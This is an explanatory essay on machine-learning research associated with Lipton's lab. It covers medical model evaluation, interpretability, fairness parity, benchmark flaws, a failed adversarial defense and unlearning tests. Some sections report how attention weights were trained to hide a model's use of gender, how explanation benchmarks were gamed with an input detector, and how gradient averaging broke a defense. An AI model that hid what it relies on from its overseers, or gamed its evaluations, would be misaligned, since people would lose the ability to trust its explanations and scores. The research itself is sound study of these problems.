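One of their examples is software that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common recording of the heart's electrical activity. Developers know who has the disease only among patients who also had an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs 20 times as much. The software would be most useful for patients whose doctors never ordered the scan, but the disease is not equally common in the two groups. As with the pneumonia classifier at the screening clinic, the share of alarms that are correct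 could be quite different for these patients.

Joshi and colleagues recommend silent trials, in which a model runs in the background without affecting treatment. One such trial showed that software for detecting a kidney obstruction in infants had become less accurate, partly because the patients' ages differed from those in the training data. But a silent trial would probably miss the asthma error, because doctors would go on treating asthma patients aggressively, most would survive, and the model's predictions would still look accurate. A randomized trial might catch the error, but patients would be harmed in the process. The researchers also recommend using existing records to estimate what would happen if doctors followed the model. That could work here if the records included enough asthma patients who did not get the extra treatment.

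A transparent model helps in this case because a doctor can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and object before anyone uses the model. The doctor still has to know why asthma patients survive, because the model cannot show that. *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence in pediatric medicine* similarly argues that explanation methods can show how a model reaches a prediction but not what a treatment would do.

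### Explaining the inside of a language model

Much recent research on explanation is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained neural network works by finding the mechanisms inside it. It does not fit neatly into either of Lipton's two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation, though he had warned that the division was not absolute. Moshkovitz and colleagues class it as post-hoc because it studies networks that nobody designed to be understood. But Lipton's notion of transparency concerns how a model works, so by his definitions a correct account of the mechanism would give some transparency, even if researchers found it only after training.

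His worry about correctness has lasted better than the classification. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) separates models that are transparent by design from post-hoc explanations, and describes the basic difficulty as telling real insight into a mechanism from "plausible storytelling". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter standard. An explanation counts as mechanistic only if it does all of the following:

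- It concerns the network itself, not the software around it.
- It refers to things that really exist inside the network.
- It gives a step-by-step chain of causes, not just a correlation.
- It makes predictions that could turn out false.

The last requirement gives researchers a way to find out that an explanation is wrong, which Lipton found missing. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field still needs help clarifying its concepts.

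Other recent papers are less careful. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) answers Lipton's criticism by noting that even complex neural networks can be interpreted in various respects. Lipton would agree, since he thought networks had a clear advantage for some kinds of post-hoc explanation. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) assumes that clinicians are unlikely to trust predictions they cannot understand. It combines the comprehensibility of a model's structure, the consistency of its explanations and their accuracy for individual patients into one weighted score. Consistent explanations could therefore offset a model's opacity, and the total would not show this.

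Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and about three quarters said explanation methods had helped them at least moderately. But 44% said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good. The lab has run several experiments on that problem.

### Attention that hides what a model uses

Many language models use attention, which gives each word in a text a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the model combines its representations of the words in proportion to them. A large weight can suggest that the word mattered. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested whether developers could make these weights misleading.

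Researchers trained models to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Most of the surgeons were men, and the researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender an even better clue. One model, a recurrent network, scored 96.4% with gender words in the text and 93.3% without them. It gave gender words 50.3% of its attention.

The researchers then trained the model again with a penalty for attention to gender words:

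$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - s)$$

Here $s$ is the total attention on gender words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When half the attention is on those words, $-\log(1 - s)$ is about 0.69, and when none is, it is zero. The penalty cut the attention on gender words to 0.08%. Accuracy stayed at 96.4%, so the model was evidently still using gender.

A recurrent network can do this because it mixes information from neighboring words before it applies attention. The word after "Ms." can carry the gender, so the network can use gender while attending to a word that seems unrelated to it. In a related task, which was to identify a person's gender from pronouns, a manipulated recurrent network was still over 99% accurate after the researchers set its attention to the pronouns to zero. A simpler model that could not mix words fell to about 50%. The simpler model had compensated for low attention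 by making its internal representations of the pronouns larger.

Three graduate students looked at biographies with words highlighted according to a model's attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. They still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3 for the originals. The sample is tiny, though the students agreed almost perfectly.

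The trick did not always work. When the recurrent network had to judge movie reviews with irrelevant sentences added, and the penalty applied to the review itself, its accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. The experiments show that a regulator can't rely on attention weights from a company that has a reason to hide something, but they don't show that attention misleads when nobody has tampered with it.

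### Explanations as lessons

Popular explanation methods often give different results. When researchers used several methods to pick the most important 10% of words in movie reviews, LIME's choices overlapped with the other methods' by only 11% to 16%, while random choices would overlap by 10%.

To compare the methods, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treated explanations as lessons. A "teacher" model classifies reviews, and a "student" model learns to imitate it from examples of its answers. Some students also see which words an explanation method highlighted. One way for a student to use them is to train its own attention to match the highlights. Then all the students take a test on new reviews with no explanations, and the score is how often they agree with the teacher:

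$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\right]$$

Withholding explanations at the test prevents a method from revealing the answer to the student, for example by highlighting the start of a review for "positive" and the next few words for "negative". In this setup, that trick made a student perform worse.

With 2,000 training examples, a BERT student agreed with the teacher 92.6% of the time without explanations and 95.2% with attention-based ones. Integrated gradients, which adds up how the output responds as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the real text, raised agreement to 93.6%. LIME made no difference. Attention-based explanations also did well with a second training method and with a student that had no attention mechanism, which matters because training a student to match its attention to the highlights might favor them.

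The lab's earlier finding that attention can mislead is compatible with its later result ranking attention best. The first experiment used models trained to hide something, while the later one used an ordinary model. The later score also measures whether an explanation helps a student predict the teacher, not whether it shows how the teacher works. Rudin's false rule about race could illustrate this difference.

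Human students did not clearly benefit from the explanations. Thirty online workers each studied 40 reviews with explanations and then guessed the model's answers on 20 more. They were right 69% of the time after seeing attention-based explanations, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers suggested that people might learn more if they could try their own inputs.

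### High scores without better explanations

Other researchers score explanations by deleting words. In the ERASER benchmark, comprehensiveness measures how much a model's confidence falls without the words an explanation highlights, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when the model is given only those words. If a model is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$.

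A review with words missing does not look like a normal review, so the test itself creates a distribution shift. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.) They added a component that detects whether the input is a whole review, only the highlighted words, or the review without them. Whole reviews go to the original model. When the highlighted words are missing, the system reports zero confidence in the original answer, which in the example raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. When it gets only the highlighted words, it reports full confidence.

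The table shows comprehensiveness on movie reviews. The system classified whole reviews equally well throughout, and nearly all of its explanations stayed the same.

| Explanation method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, random words scored higher than any real method did without it.

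Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a benchmark designed to catch explanations that merely encode the answer. It uses a separate model, trained on reviews with random words missing, to check whether the explanation alone is enough to predict the right label. For each review, the researchers highlighted the ten words most typical of the label the original model had predicted. Given only those words, the separate model was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model on whole reviews. The gap was too small to count as cheating under their 10% threshold.

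Hsia and colleagues argued that a benchmark has to reward real improvements, even if honest researchers would not build such a detector, because its purpose is to make people compete for high scores. This matters because 56% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model, while only 11% included a study with users. Hsia and colleagues did not rule out a sound measure. They noted that researchers proposed and rejected several definitions of privacy before settling on differential privacy, a rigorous mathematical standard.

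## Standards of evidence in machine learning research

Explanation benchmarks are one example of evidence that looks stronger than it is. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four habits that produce such evidence across machine learning papers. They wrote for a debate workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning and did not claim to be balanced. They took most of their examples from established researchers and their own work because criticism could hurt students, who would have less chance to reply.

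### The four habits

One habit Lipton and Steinhardt criticized is presenting speculation as explanation. Batch normalization, a popular technique introduced in 2015, rescales the signals that pass between the layers of a neural network. Its inventors wrote that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", or changes during training in the distribution of each layer's inputs. They never said how to measure those changes, so readers could not tell whether the claim was true. Later work suggested it might be wrong, but other papers were already repeating it as well known. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted speculation that was labeled as such. They praised the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, for keeping its comparison with sexual reproduction in a section called "Motivation".

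Researchers also tend to report better results without finding out what caused them. Suppose they make three changes to a model and its accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. An ablation study removes one change at a time. If accuracy stays at 85% without the first change or without the second, but falls to 80% without the third, then the third was essential and the others probably added little. Without ablations, all three changes would seem to have improved the model.

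In language modeling, researchers credited a series of improvements to new network designs. Gábor Melis and colleagues then tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, with equal care for old and new designs. The standard LSTM, a design hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

Lipton and Steinhardt took the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer. Their example is the paper on Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting a network's weights during training. The paper includes a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, where the error is shaped like a single bowl. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem does not explain Adam's good results there, and its proof also turned out to be wrong. Lipton recalled an experienced colleague telling him that one of his papers needed more equations because reviewers tend to take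 them as a sign of depth.

The fourth habit is misuse of language. Some researchers give a method or task a name that implies more than they have shown, such as "reading comprehension". Others stretch an established term. "Deconvolution" means reversing a mathematical operation called convolution, but many deep learning papers use it for a different operation. Comparisons with people can also mislead. A 2017 paper reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer, but its test images came from the same distribution as the training data.

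The list of suggestive names includes Lipton's own "intrinsic fear," a method he and his colleagues devised for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A program that has learned to avoid a disaster stops encountering examples of it, and may then forget what it learned and repeat the mistake. To counter this, they added a second network that estimates the probability of disaster within a few steps, which they called "fear," and a penalty that grows with this estimate.

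Steinhardt admitted similar faults. He had claimed, without running an experiment, that irrelevant features give attackers more room, and had included a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with his proposed algorithm.

### When fairness borrows its terms from law

Research on fairness shows the harm a borrowed term can do. In American employment law, disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, including discrimination through a proxy. (Literacy tests for voters are the classic example of a proxy.) Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. Technical papers reduced both to simple conditions. A model avoided "disparate treatment" if it did not take the protected characteristic as an input, and "disparate impact" if it gave each group favorable decisions at about the same rate.

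In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley studied algorithms designed to bring the hiring rates of men and women together without giving the finished model gender as an input. The algorithms use gender only during training.

The researchers generated data on 2,000 imaginary job applicants. The men had 11 years of experience on average and the women 5. Past hiring had depended on experience alone, and an applicant with about 10 years had an even chance of being hired. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. One of these algorithms nearly equalized the hiring rates of men and women by favoring long hair. It rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted some less experienced men because theirs was long.

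A model that does not take gender as an input can raise women's hiring rate only through features that differ between women and men. Suppose the other features $x$ determine gender $z$ exactly, so that $z = g(x)$. Then any rule $f(x, z)$ can be rewritten as $f(x, g(x))$, which makes the same decisions without using gender as an input. If the features only partly indicate gender, the model favors people whose features are typical of women, regardless of their gender.

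Lipton and colleagues proved that, for any chosen hiring rates for men and women, using gender openly gives the most accurate decisions. An employer would rank men and women separately by predicted chance of success, then set a cutoff for each group. Any other rule with the same rates must pass over someone in favor of a lower-ranked person of the same gender.

The researchers also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's program. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The gender-blind algorithm then rejected 43 applicants whom an ordinary model would have admitted. Five of them were women whose other features resembled those of men.

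The algorithm could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate cutoffs for men and women reached only 78.3% at the same accuracy, but they could get close to 100% while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. The legality of separate cutoffs is debated, but a court that allowed the "blind" model because it ignores gender would be misled by the technical definition, since the model sorts people by gender indirectly. To avoid this confusion, the researchers called the technical conditions treatment parity and impact parity.

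In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argued that most fairness metrics measure the distance from an imagined fair world, and that closing this gap can do harm if nobody asks what caused it, who should correct it and what the correction will do. The metrics also miss some injustices, such as when a judge treats all groups the same by denying parole to every defendant.

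### Fast research or careful research

Lipton and Steinhardt suspected several causes for the faults they found in machine learning papers. Strong results may have made researchers complacent about weak arguments. The field had grown quickly since about 2012, so each reviewer had more papers and a smaller share of reviewers were experienced. Journalists and investors also rewarded exciting language. Lipton and Steinhardt described these causes as speculation, along with their suggestion that the faults were becoming more common. Their examples show that respected papers have these faults, but they picked the examples by hand, so the examples can't establish a trend.

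"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship," by Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, advises researchers to ask what worked and why, as well as how well it worked. It recommends analyzing a model's errors, running ablations and checking that results hold across different settings or datasets. It also suggests that researchers test an explanation by asking whether they would rely on it to get a system working. It encourages reviewers to ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" By this standard, a paper that reports one successful idea and two failures deserves more credit than one that combines all three and claims the same improvement, even though the second may look more impressive.

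Several people who read drafts of "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" objected that untidy research might progress faster. They compared it to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which estimates each step from a few examples. These steps are noisier than steps computed from all the data, but they take so much less computation that training usually finishes sooner. The 2012 paper that set off the boom in deep learning supports this view. It combined several techniques without ablations to test which ones mattered, and some proved unnecessary. But the results were so important, and the experiments took so much computation, that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. High standards slow publication in economics, where a single paper can take years to publish.

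Lipton and Steinhardt accepted much of this. They replied that meeting their standards often takes only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing, and that a good idea should be published even if it cannot meet those standards. They also pointed out that careful studies of how networks train had helped make deep learning successful. The reply is convincing for small experiments but weaker for large language models, where an ablation can mean repeating an expensive training run.

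The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the paper in a 2019 commentary, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) presented it to people interested in policy. More recently, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) tried to build the paper's advice into software. *pAI/MSc* describes their system of 23 specialized AI agents, which turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper. They listed speculation, mathiness and unclear sources of gains among the field's known faults, and designed the system to counter them. The agents that work on theory share only limited information with those that run experiments, because agents that shared more tended to adopt each other's blind spots. The system can check that a draft has all its parts, but people still have to judge whether the science is right.

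The concern about too few reviewers looks stronger now than it did in 2018. arXiv, the server where most machine learning papers first appear, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a limit on submissions from October 1, describing it as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Each person may submit up to two papers a month, and Avasthi (2026) noted that rejected papers count toward the limit. According to 闻乐 (2026), arXiv complained of thin papers and of "salami" papers, which are made by splitting one study into several. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October.

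The limit restricts the number of papers but doesn't address the four habits, all of which could still appear in two papers a month. It has also revived the argument about speed. Avasthi objected that the pace of published science will now depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. AI may give researchers less reason to leave out ablations if agents can run them overnight.

### Testing what the field takes for granted

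The ACMI Lab has run many experiments of the kind that Lipton and Steinhardt recommended. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested five benchmarks in which a model answers questions about a passage. They trained models on data with either the passages or the questions scrambled, so only the other part was useful. The table gives scores in percent on some of the tasks.

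| Task | Both | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 3 (machine-generated stories) | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Who-did-What (news) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN (news) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, the "question" is a sentence with a word missing, and the passage is the 20 sentences before it. A model chose the missing verb from ten candidates slightly more accurately without the passage than with it. On Who-did-What, a model that never saw the real question was right about half the time, although each question had 3.5 possible answers on average. The CNN benchmark's questions were harder to answer without the full input because its creators had replaced names with anonymous markers, so a model could not rely on what it had learned about particular people.

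Some of these results reflect weak models as well as weak benchmarks. On the bAbI task, a model that does better without the question has failed to use the question properly. SQuAD's question-only score is low partly because its format requires a model to pick the answer out of the passage. Still, a new method could score higher on several of these benchmarks without being any better at combining question and passage, and no one would know unless the researchers also tested it with the question or the passage removed. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that papers introducing a dataset were more likely to be accepted if they left out such tests.

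One popular response to easy benchmarks was adversarial data collection, in which people write questions for a model to answer and are paid more when it gets them wrong. Researchers hoped that training on these harder questions would make models more robust. Earlier comparisons did not show whether any benefit came from the method or from differences in the workers and texts. To find out, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran a seven-month randomized experiment that cost about $50,000 (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, 2021).

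The researchers randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All the groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each one that fooled the model. The researchers then built training sets with equal numbers of questions from the same passages.

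Training on adversarial questions mostly helped with other adversarial questions. On three older adversarial test sets, RoBERTa's exact-match accuracy was 6 to 9 percentage points higher when it was trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when it was trained on ordinary questions. But on 12 datasets from other sources, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse. A likely reason is that people trying to fool a model write unusual questions, so training on them introduces its own distribution shift. For instance, more of the adversarial questions required reasoning about numbers.

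Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019) found a related problem in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label. The examples one model chose did not reliably help to train a different model. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) found that pretraining a summarization model on nonsense documents made of random strings of letters worked nearly as well as pretraining it on real text, so most of the benefit cannot have come from knowledge in the real text.

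Developers often make medical language models by training a general model further on medical text. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models, and two that also handle images, with the general models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt chosen to suit the medical model can make it look better than it is. They also checked whether each difference was larger than chance would explain.

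When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical language models beat the general-purpose models they were adapted from in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%. These models are old, and the tests covered only answering medical questions, not writing notes or other clinical work. But a hospital that is offered a specialized medical model today could ask for the same comparison.

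### A defense that failed

Lipton's own work has failed a test of this kind. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model fail. For images, attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli, Lipton and colleagues (2018) proposed Stochastic Activation Pruning as a defense. Each time the network runs, it drops some of its internal signals at random, mostly weak ones, and strengthens the rest. In their tests, a network with this defense withstood attacks better than one without it.

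Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the defense had mainly interfered with the gradients the attack relied on. The network changed at random on every run, so the gradient from any single run was noisy. They averaged the gradient over many runs, which canceled much of the noise. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, their attack cut the defended network's accuracy to 0% while changing each pixel by at most about 8 of 255 brightness levels. Seven of the nine defenses they examined from the same conference had gradients that misled attackers in some way.

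The original experiments had not ruled out that the attack was simply too weak. Lipton and his colleagues tested a later defense, against misspellings, more rigorously. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found that changing one well-chosen character in each movie review cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Adding a model that predicts the intended words before BERT processes the review raised accuracy to 75%. There are only a limited number of ways to change one character, so the researchers could try them all instead of relying on a gradient. The defense does not protect against other attacks, such as replacing whole words.

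### Checking whether a model has forgotten

The lab has recently applied the same scrutiny to unlearning, the removal of particular facts from a trained language model, for example to protect privacy. It is hard to tell whether an unlearning method has worked, because the model may have learned a fact from many sources and may retain it even when it no longer appears in the model's output.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created the TOFU benchmark to measure how well unlearning methods remove specific information from a trained model. They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and trained a model on them. An unlearning method then has to remove what the model learned about some of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the model has no other source of information about them, and researchers can compare it with a model that was never trained on the removed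 authors. None of the methods in the original study came close to matching that model.

Other groups introduced more methods, benchmarks and metrics, and their results were hard to compare. OpenUnlearning, which Dorna, Mekala and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, combines 13 methods, 16 metrics and three benchmarks, including TOFU, in one framework. To test the metrics, the researchers trained some models on the facts and others without them, then checked whether each metric could distinguish the two groups. They also checked how the metrics changed after they altered the models, for example with a little more training, which can bring back facts that a model seemed to have lost.
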